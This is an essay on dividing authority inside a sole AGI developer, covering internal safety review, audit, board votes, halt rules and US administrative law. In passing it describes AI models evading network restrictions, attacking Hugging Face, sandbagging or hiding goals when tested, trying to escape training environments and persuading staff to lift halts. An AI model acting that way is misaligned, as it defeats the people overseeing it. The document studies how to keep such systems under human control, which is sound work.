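# Separation of powers and independent safety functions inside a sole AGI developer

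## What it means to divide power inside one AGI developer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A sole developer would be a company or government project that was the only one building AGI, with no rival close behind. Separation of powers inside a sole developer means giving different bodies distinct authority over the most important decisions, so that no one leader can make them alone. The idea comes from constitutional government, and banks, nuclear agencies and government departments have used versions of it for decades.

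Whether there should be a sole developer at all is a separate dispute. A single project would end the race between Western companies and might make their models harder to steal, but it would also put an extraordinary amount of power in one place. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes centralising and stresses that its conclusion is very uncertain. The argument has since entered ordinary politics in the United States. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed government control, and in October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued for nationalisation.

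### What a sole developer loses

Competing AI companies check one another without anyone having designed the arrangement. Rivals have the expertise to find fault with each other's systems and something to gain from publishing it. As Forethought points out, they also have reasons to publish safety research, so as to look more responsible than their competitors, and to build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published the results of testing each other's models, which showed flaws on both sides. Among other things, Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with misuse. This is modest evidence, since both firms had agreed to the exercise and it covered only models already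 on public sale, but nobody else was as well equipped to run the tests.

Staff who can change employer are another check. Jacob Coxon spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and publicly attacked both when he resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how high the stakes were, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". He could compare the two from the inside because he had worked at both. Two senior Anthropic researchers then publicly backed parts of the criticism while keeping their jobs, a risk that is easier to take when another company would hire you quickly. A member of Anthropic's safety team had already left in late August to join METR, an independent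 organisation that evaluates AI systems. A few days after Coxon's announcement, they explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

Finally, outsiders can test one firm's claims against another's, or against its own conduct. In November 2026 an outside group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slowdown (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Under a monopoly, outsiders could still compare the firm with its own past if they still had the data.

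With a sole developer, the check from rivals disappears entirely. Most of the check from staff disappears too, because they could still resign and speak out but would have no other developer to join or to compare theirs with. Outside testing continues only as far as the developer allows it or the law requires it. A Forethought note points out that a company with competitors has to sell its best systems to keep up, but a single project doesn't, so outsiders might never get access to the most capable model. The note also suggests that a single project could more easily train secret loyalties into its models, meaning hidden dispositions to serve particular people, because fewer independent experts would be in a position to discover them.

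Rivalry also does harm. Benton thinks competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Samuel Marks, one of the two Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, said the companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. A sole developer would be free of some of that pressure, but not all of it. Forethought expects that teams within one project could race each other, and that centralising in the West would probably prompt China to speed up. The leaders of a sole developer would therefore still have reasons, some of them sincere, to want to remove an inconvenient safety check.

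### One decision, with the functions joined and then split

An AGI developer does four kinds of work that matter here. Research trains models and makes them more capable. Deployment decides who may use a model, including the developer's own staff, for what purpose and with what permissions. Safety review judges beforehand whether the developer should train a model further, use it internally or release it. Internal audit checks afterwards whether the controls worked, and reports to the board instead of management.

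The effect of splitting these functions is clearest in the decision to start using a new model inside the organisation. That decision comes before any public release, and outsiders see little of it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that arise before release, and they find that external checks leave internal use largely uncovered. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a detailed design for a government-run project, likewise places the greatest risks in training the largest model and deploying it internally. Nolan reports that models under internal test at OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken unsanctioned actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

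Suppose one executive runs all four functions. A training run ends, and the new model writes code far better than the last one. The research staff want to put it to work on its own successor straight away, with access to the shared code and the computing cluster. Safety testers report that in two trials out of forty the model tried to get round a restriction on network access, which might be a fault in the test or a warning. The executive, who has promised the board results by spring and would have to explain any delay, decides, perhaps sincerely, that the test was noisy, and the model goes into use. Six months later an auditor on the executive's own staff correctly confirms that everyone followed the procedure, because the procedure required only the executive's approval.

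If each function instead has its own head, the head of research can ask to use the model but cannot switch it on. The safety reviewers receive the model itself and the raw logs, where before they might have had a summary from research. They rerun the trials, then either refuse or approve with conditions, such as no outbound network connection and a person's sign-off on every change to shared code. Deployment holds the credentials and issues them only with written approval. Some months later, the auditors check whether the safety tests measured the model's real behaviour, whether the network connection was in fact closed, and whether anyone bypassed the approval step. These checks correspond roughly to the levels of audit that Gomez and colleagues distinguish. The auditors report their findings to the board.

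An executive determined to ignore the two bad trials would find that harder in this organisation. The executive could persuade or replace the head of safety review, or get deployment to issue credentials without an approval and hope that audit never notices. Either way, at least one other person has to cooperate, and it will probably leave a record.

The split slows the developer down, and reviewers will sometimes hold up a harmless model. It also leaves a gap, because researchers run a model constantly while they train and test it, and somebody has to decide when experimenting becomes use. If the head of research decides, the head of research controls the gate. All of this changes if AI systems come to do most of the work in all four offices.

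### Madison's argument

James Madison made the classic case for arrangements of this kind in *The Federalist 51*, one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Writing in 1788, he argued that because limits imposed from outside had proved inadequate, the branches of government should be designed to resist one another. Each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Nor should they depend on the others for their pay, or their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". The people who hold each office also need both "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist when another branch encroaches. The design requires no special virtue, because it ties an official's ambition to the rights of the office, so that even a judge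 or legislator who only wants to defend their own power helps protect the public.

Madison made an exception for judges that also matters for AI developers. He was willing to let another branch choose them because their work requires particular qualifications and because permanent tenure "must soon destroy all sense of dependence" on whoever chose them. By the same reasoning, a chief executive could pick the head of safety review, provided that the chief executive could not later dismiss that person.

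Madison doubted that an absolute veto was a safe or sufficient defence for a weak branch of government. On ordinary occasions its holder might lack the firmness to use it, and on extraordinary occasions might abuse it. A safety head with the power to halt any training run faces much the same problem. Blocking a launch that the whole organisation has worked on for a year takes nerve, and a person who does it twice may lose the power to do it again. Madison preferred to give the weaker branch an ally inside the stronger one. The nearest equivalent in a company would be a board committee that expects to hear directly from the safety head.

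### The problem of the common superior

The main doubt about separating powers inside a single organisation is that the heads of research and safety review normally answer to the same chief executive, who sets both budgets and settles disputes between them. Branches of a state, by contrast, have separate elections, separate budgets and courts to which they can take their disputes.

Madison thought rival interests could check each other in private affairs as well as public ones, and saw this especially in the subordinate offices of government, where each official acts as a check on another. But subordinate officials have a superior who wants the check to work. A firm that requires two signatures on every large payment is protecting its owners from its clerks, and the owners have no wish to abolish the rule. Dividing power inside a sole AGI developer is supposed to restrain the people at the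 top, who can also reorganise the company. The success of checks on subordinates is therefore weak evidence that checks on leaders will work.

Forethought argues that competition forces a company to keep its customers from going elsewhere, whereas the checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Forethought also asks what, concretely, would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once the project had become enormously powerful, and had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

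The three lines model, the most widely used template for internal checks, has the same weakness. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The first line is the people who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is specialists, such as a compliance department, who help to manage those risks and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board. The board hires and fires the chief auditor and can meet that person without managers present. In July 2026 the IIA's *Statements of Position* replaced the older paper on the model with a revised version that keeps the core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

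Research and deployment sit in the first line of an AGI developer, safety review in the second and audit in the third. Safety review could stop a dangerous step, but the older IIA paper described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", since they form part of management's own decisions. Internal audit is independent, but it protects that independence by staying out of management's decisions, so it does not stop dangerous steps. Regulators in some countries have partly addressed this problem in banks by requiring senior risk officers to report to the board as well. That helps only as far as the board is separate from the chief executive, and the IIA paper noted that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may also chair the board.

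Divided authority inside one organisation may still work, but an outsider can learn very little from an organisation chart with four boxes on it.

### Five questions for every case

Organisations of many kinds have tried to check their own leaders, and the same five questions help in comparing them.

1. **Who appoints and dismisses the checkers?** Dismissal probably matters more, for the reason Madison gave about judges. A rule that limits when and by whom an official can lose the job (removal protection) does for a safety head what tenure does for a judge.

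2. **Who pays them?** This covers salaries and bonuses, and also the budget of the unit. In an AI developer it covers computing power too, since reviewers who cannot get time on the machines cannot rerun anybody's tests. A reviewer who holds shares in the developer also gains from a successful launch.

3. **What can they see?** Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors might need into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, the design of controls), operational (interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code, test results). Auditors who get only the first two can confirm that a rule exists without learning whether anyone follows it. Wider access raises the risk of a leak, and a sole developer would have a ready-made security argument for keeping its checkers in the dark.

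4. **What can they stop?** Some checkers can refuse, some can only delay, and many can only write a report. It also matters who may override a refusal, and what happens if the checkers have not finished by the launch date. Where silence counts as consent, a leader can win by keeping the reviewers short of time.

5. **What happened when leaders pushed back?** This question deserves the most weight, because almost any arrangement looks sound in years when nobody powerful wants to get past it. The open forms of pushing back are dismissals, budget cuts and reorganisations. A quieter one is capture, the drift of a checking unit towards the interests of those it checks, which can leave every formal power in place and nobody willing to use it.

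## A 2025 design for a single government-run AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is probably the most detailed plan yet for a sole AGI developer with divided authority. It assumes that the United States government has taken AGI development away from private companies and put it into one project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make such a project less dangerous, without arguing that it should or will happen. The answers come from interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and from institutions that already manage dangerous technology, such as nuclear regulators. Nobody has tried the plan on a real AI project, so it is better evidence of what a careful designer would include than of what would work.

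### Who reports to whom

The organisation chart shows where information goes but doesn't specify who commands whom. The technical teams that work directly with models must report their findings to the project's leadership (its board and certain executive branch officials), to the internal auditors, and to a team that only estimates risk. They must report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and each time effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. They must also report whenever a model shows one of a list of named capabilities. The threshold for reporting a capability is well below the threshold for halting work, so the leadership should hear about a problem before it has to act.

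Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC for urgent alerts. The US government set up CRITIC in 1959 to carry warnings of national security threats to the President and other top officials, and it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. The version for an AGI project would deliver each alert to the President and the relevant teams at the same time. This saves time and helps divide power, because a manager cannot hold back a message that the auditors already have.

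Hastings-Woodhouse's plan also gives the job of estimating foreign rivals' progress to a separate division, perhaps in the Department of Defense, instead of to the people who build AGI. One reason is that several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the atomic bomb project less cautious than it should have been. Another is that, in an AGI project, the claim that China is about to get there first would probably be the most persuasive reason for overruling a safety objection.

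### The bodies that share authority

Congress would create the board by statute and give it binding power over two main kinds of decision: whether to train a large model at a new level of compute, and whether to use a trained model inside the project for particular research purposes. Its members would be civilians with enough technical knowledge to judge the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with the Interim Committee, which advised the President on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, a better model. It has up to five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. It can only make recommendations,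 however, so for binding power Hastings-Woodhouse looks to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors.

The AGI board would judge only technical safety. The rest of the government would decide how to use a powerful model and what to tell China after a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two roles are hard to separate, since fear of a rival can change how much risk people find acceptable without their noticing. Finding members would also be hard. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk, so Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a strong publication record as a qualification and suggests recruiting from independent research groups such as METR.

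The risk monitors form a separate team because estimating a danger and deciding what to do about it are different jobs. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council warned that blurring the two can distort the estimates, since the decision depends on value judgements. The council did not recommend separate staff because it feared the two groups would communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams, with frequent joint meetings to keep them communicating. At each major stage, the monitors would estimate a rough probability for every bad outcome and for catastrophe overall. As Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, nobody has a reliable way to produce these numbers, which makes unwelcome ones easier to dismiss. With the board's approval, the monitors might also use the project's own models as forecasters, though these are the kind of system whose danger is being assessed.

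The internal auditors would check that staff follow the safety rules and, more ambitiously, look for ways the rules could fail even when everyone follows them. Government auditors are unlikely to have the expertise for this, so the plan calls for a specialist team, possibly under a special inspector general.

The plan also includes a dissent channel that must settle objections. Some government agencies let employees register disagreement, but their leaders have little obligation to respond. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, examines the technical question and the objector can appeal. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, and stronger whistleblower law would support the channel. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests filling the panel from the audit team.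 The usual reason for keeping auditors out of management's decisions counts against this, since an auditor who ruled a test adequate would be a poor judge of that ruling in a later audit.

### One training run and four votes

If the project wanted to train its largest model yet, the technical team would have to go to the board at four points, each time with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Other industries work this way. American reactor designers, for example, must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. If the team could not show that the next step was safe, the project would not take it, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

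The first vote comes before pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. There is no model to test yet, so the case has to rely on smaller models and the plan for the run. The risk monitors add their own estimate of what might go wrong.

The second comes after pre-training and before post-training, when staff fine-tune the model and add safety features. By now the team can examine the model itself. But models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and might deliberately underperform or conceal their goals, so clean test results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the builders to make a positive argument that the model is safe, which might draw on an understanding of its inner workings or on a mathematical proof.

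The third vote comes before anyone uses the model inside the project. The board could, for example, let it help with safety research but not with designing its successor. The safety case must also include an emergency plan for dangers that appear once the model is in use. The board holds the fourth kind of vote whenever someone wants to give the model more access to systems, data or computing power. If the board had approved a model on condition that it had no outbound network connection, lifting that condition would require a new vote.

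Each of these votes needs a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the fraction, but with five members and a two-thirds rule, four would have to agree and any two could block. If the party limit carried over from the nuclear board, at least one of the four would have to come from outside the largest party. A simple majority would suffice for reversible, less risky matters, such as approving a new evaluation technique.

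A board of five could get more requests than it could review once models were doing thousands of tasks at once, and it would be tempted to approve permissions in batches. A more serious problem, which Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged in 2025, is that nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for a model far more capable than those of the day. A board that applied the rule strictly should therefore be expected to refuse permission, and the plan accepts that pauses are likely. The project's leaders would see these refusals as a constant obstacle, so pressure to get round the board would arise during ordinary work, long before any crisis.

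### A junior engineer stops the run

A run can also become dangerous between votes. If a junior engineer on a night shift sees the model trying to break out of its training environment, the plan lets the engineer halt the run at once, without a superior's permission, by contacting only one designated person. Senior staff rotate through this post, and whoever is on duty has no dealings with the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk them out of the halt.

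Keeping the run halted takes progressively more senior approval. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, the engineer sends a written justification within the hour to the risk monitors and the internal compliance team, which seems to be the audit team under another name. If the threat looks credible, it is referred within several more hours to the board and a senior official in the executive branch. Unless someone has resolved it lower down, the board then decides whether to resume the run or extend the pause. To resume, the board needs a safety case from the technical team and, going by the plan's example of a consequential decision, a supermajority.

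Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops it, and airlines train junior crew members to speak up. These precedents suggest that large organisations can tolerate giving junior staff the authority to stop work. But Toyota's managers want to find defects, and a stopped assembly line does not threaten a national programme. The precedents are much better evidence that a project would tolerate a halt of an hour than one of three weeks.

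The rules for ending a pause are ambiguous. If a longer pause needs more senior approval, the pause would seem to lapse without it, so an executive could end a halt by withholding approval. If restarting needs a safety case and a supermajority, the run would seem to stay off until the board acts, so two members of a five-member board could keep it off indefinitely. Hastings-Woodhouse appears to intend the second reading for serious cases, but Congress would have to specify that.

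The right to pause could also be used for sabotage, since someone could stop run after run and claim safety as the reason. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk teams would review quickly. That review would come too late if an AI could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, a possibility Hastings-Woodhouse calls speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. The footnote describes immediate authority for all staff as the most cautious policy and relies on senior sign-off after an hour to limit the damage. This policy looks worth the risk from a lone saboteur, because an hour's halt does little harm and the engineer has to justify it. It would work less well against several people taking turns, or against a foreign agent who did not mind losing the job.

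The President could also order an immediate halt without anyone else's approval, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. Because the data centres would have no connection to outside networks, the order would go through the designated person inside the project. A power only to stop runs is safer than a power to start them, but the President could still use it as leverage if the project's leaders displeased the White House. The plan also leaves open whether the board could restart a run that the President had stopped.

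To stop a coup by people inside the project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention, both of which the President commands. These measures might defeat a rogue director, but they would be useless if the President were among the plotters. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the wider danger of concentrated power as serious but outside the paper's scope.

### Emptying the board, or ignoring it

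The board would see as much as contractors on site, and it could refuse, but the plan reserves no budget or computing power for the board or the risk monitors. Protection against dismissal is a bigger weakness. Under the law on the nuclear board, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, members serve five-year terms and may have no significant financial relationship with the Department of Energy or its contractors. The section that creates the board does not limit when the President may dismiss them.

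Adding such a clause for an AGI board would probably no longer work. In June 2026, nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse's paper, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress may no longer protect the members of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. A board that can forbid the government to train a model almost certainly exercises executive power. Its binding vote makes this board stronger than the nuclear one, but also most clearly exposes its members to dismissal. Congress could seek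 an exception, since the court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, but it could not count on getting one.

A President can weaken an independent board without firing anyone, by leaving its seats empty. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has lacked a quorum since its chair retired in January 2025, and since that October it has had one member out of five, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. By November 2026 the White House had still not nominated enough people to restore the quorum, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The law only requires the President to nominate someone within 180 days of a member's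 term expiring or to explain the delay to a Senate committee, and to explain again every 90 days while the delay continues.

The Department of Energy then began to withhold information. In an April letter to the Secretary of Energy, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) objected to the department's claim, in a memo, that the Secretary could refuse access by judging a matter to be outside the board's jurisdiction, without giving the board a say. Some officials had also cited the missing quorum as the reason for not responding. The board pointed out that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, with or without a quorum.

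By July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) was reporting to Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and that the Secretary had not answered the April letter. The board had been unable to review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas. This is the board's own account, but it lists the refusals by date and quotes the department's reasons, such as that a meeting was "pre-decisional". This happened while the department was increasing production, and a sole AGI developer's leaders would be most impatient with their own board at roughly the same stage.

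When the nuclear board lost its quorum, the department kept working. If the AGI project needs a binding supermajority vote to proceed, a board without members stops the project, and a President who wants AGI has to fill the seats. This is the best protection in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, so an impatient leader would try to change the rule. In 2022 Congress loosened the nuclear board's quorum rule, letting the chair make recommendations with one other member's agreement while the board lacked a quorum, for up to a year. The same emergency clause in an AGI statute would sound reasonable, but it would let two presidential appointees approve a training run.

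The executive might also ignore a vote. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board legal authority but no means of enforcing it. The nuclear board's remedy is to write to Congress, which helped in 2021, after an earlier dispute over access, by telling the two agencies to write down how they would work together. The board now accuses the department of breaching that agreement. An AGI board's refusal would have a clearer legal status than an unanswered letter, but the project would be secret, few outsiders would know about the vote, and the staff at the data centre would report to the people ignoring it.

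### Separating the builder from the governors

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a design that would give the governors some physical control. The philosopher's model is Intelsat, an international organisation set up to run communications satellites. A group of democratic countries would own the project, which would contract out the building of AGI to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors. Companies could buy shares but would have no vote, so the builder could not help choose its overseers.

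The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and what limits to put on the values the model is trained to follow. One such limit would prevent the model from being loyal to a single country or person.

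Of the two conditions, the agreement of six of the nine founders matters more than the two-thirds vote. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and to reach two-thirds it would need almost all of the 15% shared by the eight other founders, or other countries' votes. But companies could buy up to 23% of the equity, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and the count left those shares out, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over two-thirds, and could meet the threshold alone. The founders' agreement would then be the only real constraint, and the draft treaty at the end of the note leaves it out.

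To deal with a country that ignored a vote, the Forethought note proposes kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of every founding member could use. It also proposes encrypting the model weights and splitting them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. Half of the data centres would also be in the United States, where the government could send people in to disable the switches. Splitting the weights would be harder to undo by force, if it proved technically feasible.

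The note has much less on what happens inside the contractor. The governors would agree on a responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, but the proposal has no equivalent of Hastings-Woodhouse's risk monitors, auditors or dissent channel. Governments could refuse to deploy a model but still depend on the company that built it for the test results.

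## Separation of functions inside United States government agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, does the work of all three branches of government. Its commissioners write rules with the force of law, bring cases against companies that break them, and judge many of those cases themselves. In the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, Congress let agencies keep such combined powers but assigned them to separate employees. Lawyers call this separation of functions, and it is probably the closest equivalent in American law to a rule that the people who build an AI model may not also approve it.

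### One case, from complaint to verdict

When FTC investigators believe that a company has cheated its customers, they take the evidence to the commissioners, who vote on whether to issue a formal complaint. If they issue one, staff lawyers prosecute the company at a hearing inside the agency, before an administrative law judge who is also an FTC employee.

Under the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the judge hearing an agency case may not discuss a disputed fact with anyone in private, or take direction from anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. The investigators and prosecutors may not help decide that case or a factually related one, and can take part only in the open, as witnesses or counsel. A separate law lets an agency dismiss such a judge only for good cause, which must be established by another body, the Merit Systems Protection Board.

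The judge writes an initial decision, which the losing side can appeal to the commissioners. The ban does not apply to the commissioners, so the people who voted to accuse the company also decide whether it is guilty. The LSU Law Center's *Agency Head* gives the usual reason, that the head of an agency has too many duties to be walled off from all but one of them. The company can then go to a federal appeals court, though it may have to obey the order in the meantime or face penalties.

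Courts enforce the rule. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (reproduced by OpenJurist), an encyclopaedia seller learned that the judge in its case had once advised an FTC commissioner. The appeals court held that the exemption covered commissioners but not their advisers, and told the FTC to find out whether the judge had dealt with the case as an adviser. An AI developer would need the same principle because its staff move between research and safety teams. Anyone who helped train a model should take no part in reviewing it, whatever their current title.

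Several other limits in the Administrative Procedure Act would exclude a government AGI project from its separation of functions. The separation applies only where another statute requires a formal hearing. It does not cover applications for a first licence, military or foreign affairs functions, or decisions that rest solely on inspections and tests. A request to train a new model closely resembles an application for a first licence, most of the evidence would come from tests, and the government might well treat the whole project as military. To separate functions within the project, Congress would have to write a new rule and decide whether it bound the project's director.

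### Rivals inside the executive

The Act protects companies from agencies, whereas Neal Katyal, a law professor at Georgetown, wanted internal divisions that would restrain the President. Katyal's *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) starts from the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when Congress passed vague laws and left the President to interpret them. Once a court accepted a broad interpretation, Congress could undo it only with enough votes to override a veto. Katyal argued that if Congress would not check the President, parts of the executive would have to check one another.

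Katyal started with overlap between agencies. If the State and Defense Departments both have a say on the treatment of prisoners of war, each has to persuade the other, and the President hears more than one view. Katyal admitted that overlap had just failed, when officials planning military commissions to try terrorism suspects kept the final details from both the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. He therefore wanted a law requiring consultation before action whenever time allowed.

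Career staff also need protection, and Katyal noted that protection from dismissal is not enough, because someone who cannot be fired can still be denied promotion indefinitely. The model was the Foreign Service, the diplomatic corps, where boards that include outsiders rank officers for promotion on written evaluations alone. Any officer can also object to policy through the State Department's Dissent Channel, and senior officials must normally send a substantive reply within two months. All 22 mid-level officers who won an award for dissent between 1968 and 1992 later reached the senior ranks. This is limited evidence that dissent is safe, because award winners are an unusual group and little can be learned from their careers about officers whose objections annoyed someone.

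Rival agencies also need a neutral official to settle their disputes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel both advises the President and rules on legal disputes between agencies, and Katyal thought that no office could do both impartially. In 2002 a deputy in that office argued that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to certain detainees. The State Department's legal adviser objected strongly, but the President adopted the deputy's view. Katyal proposed that a separate Director of Adjudication rule on disputes between agencies, serving a four-year term that straddled presidential elections. The President could overrule the Director but would have to report doing so to Congress.

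The reporting duty is meant to discourage the use of a power without taking it away. Katyal had helped draft similar Justice Department rules, under which the Attorney General can block a special prosecutor but must notify Congress. He conceded that a Congress controlled by the President's party might read such reports and do nothing, though elections every two years should give them some effect.

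### The public, the courts and Congress

Jon Michaels, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a rivalry of this kind inside ordinary agencies. His paper *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* traces checks and balances from the Constitution into the agencies and then into privatised government. Inside an agency, political appointees push the President's programme. Career civil servants, protected by tenure, can insist on evidence and law. Members of the public comment on proposed rules and sue over finished ones. The appointees roughly stand in for the President, the civil servants for the courts and the public for Congress. Privatisation weakens this balance, because a contractor's staff have no tenure and the contractor wants to please its client. The international project that MacAskill proposes, in which a company builds AGI under contract, would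 have the same weakness.

Gillian Metzger of Columbia Law School argued in 2009 that internal checks and the outside branches depend on each other. Congress creates the internal offices, funds them and protects their staff, and judges can give more weight to decisions that expert staff reached by proper procedure. The internal offices in turn supply information that Congress and the courts need. Raven-Hansen, in *Executive Self-Controls*, similarly takes Madison's remark that men are not angels to mean that government needs both internal and external controls. On this view, an AGI developer that created such offices would also need an outside body to defend them.

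### Objections

The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, whom voters can replace. On this view, an official the President cannot dismiss is not accountable to voters. Katyal replied that a President can be in charge of a branch without being free to organize it at will. Congress divided the armed forces into four services, and nobody seriously thinks that is unconstitutional. Katyal added that voters cannot punish decisions they never hear about, which would be a serious problem for a secret AGI project. The theory has little force for a private developer because its chief executive is not elected by the public.

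A more practical worry is that protected staff will obstruct leaders who are entitled to decide. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) (2026), which runs the federal workforce, defended its new rule on career staff as a way to make government more responsive to voters. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* explains that employees may disagree with the President's priorities but risk dismissal if they actively undermine them. This distinction is hard to apply to a safety reviewer, who disagrees with a launch by refusing to approve it.

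Internal checks also take time. Alexander Hamilton defended a single President partly because one person could act quickly and in secret, and Katyal accepted that speed matters in a crisis. Katyal's proposal therefore allowed temporary departures from the rules, with a review afterwards. That works if emergencies are rare, but leaders of an AGI project who believed China was six months behind would think they were in a constant emergency.

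### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held that this limit was unconstitutional, a ruling that would leave Hastings-Woodhouse's board open to dismissal. The majority reasoned that writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court all use executive power, and that the President must be able to dismiss at will anyone who uses that power on the President's behalf. The Court overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same limit at the same agency.

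The court decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar limits at dozens of other commissions are now legally precarious. The justices expressly left open how the ruling applies to judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. They did not address "inferior officers", the lower-ranking officials whom a department head can appoint and supervise. *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, made an exception for the Federal Reserve based on the central bank's distinct history.

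The ruling left in place the Administrative Procedure Act's separation of investigators from judges. But that separation never applied to the commissioners, who make the agency's final decision and whom the President can now dismiss. A company could therefore have a hearing in which those roles were strictly separated and still lose to commissioners who feared for their jobs. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that agencies keep their power to judge disputes in-house, "but now the house is white". Congress could take such powers back, but Gorsuch expected Presidents to veto the attempt, the same problem Katyal had described twenty years earlier.

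Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that the other safeguards fail once commissioners can be dismissed at will. A rule that no party may hold more than three of five seats means little if the President can fire everyone from the other party, and by the time of the ruling the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. Justice Elena Kagan joined the dissent, although the majority quoted a well-known defence of presidential control over agencies that she had written as a professor in 2001.

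### Career staff

Most career civil servants can be fired only for cause and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In January 2025, Trump ordered a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career posts that influence policy. People in these posts have different notice and appeal rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The plan covered about 50,000 employees, but Bednar's *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports that the final order made just over 8,000 removable at will. In August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, according to Heckman's *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (2026).

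Several lawsuits contest the change. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exception for policy posts to cover only political appointees. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* notes that the shorter list is easier to defend because senior staff often deal with policy.

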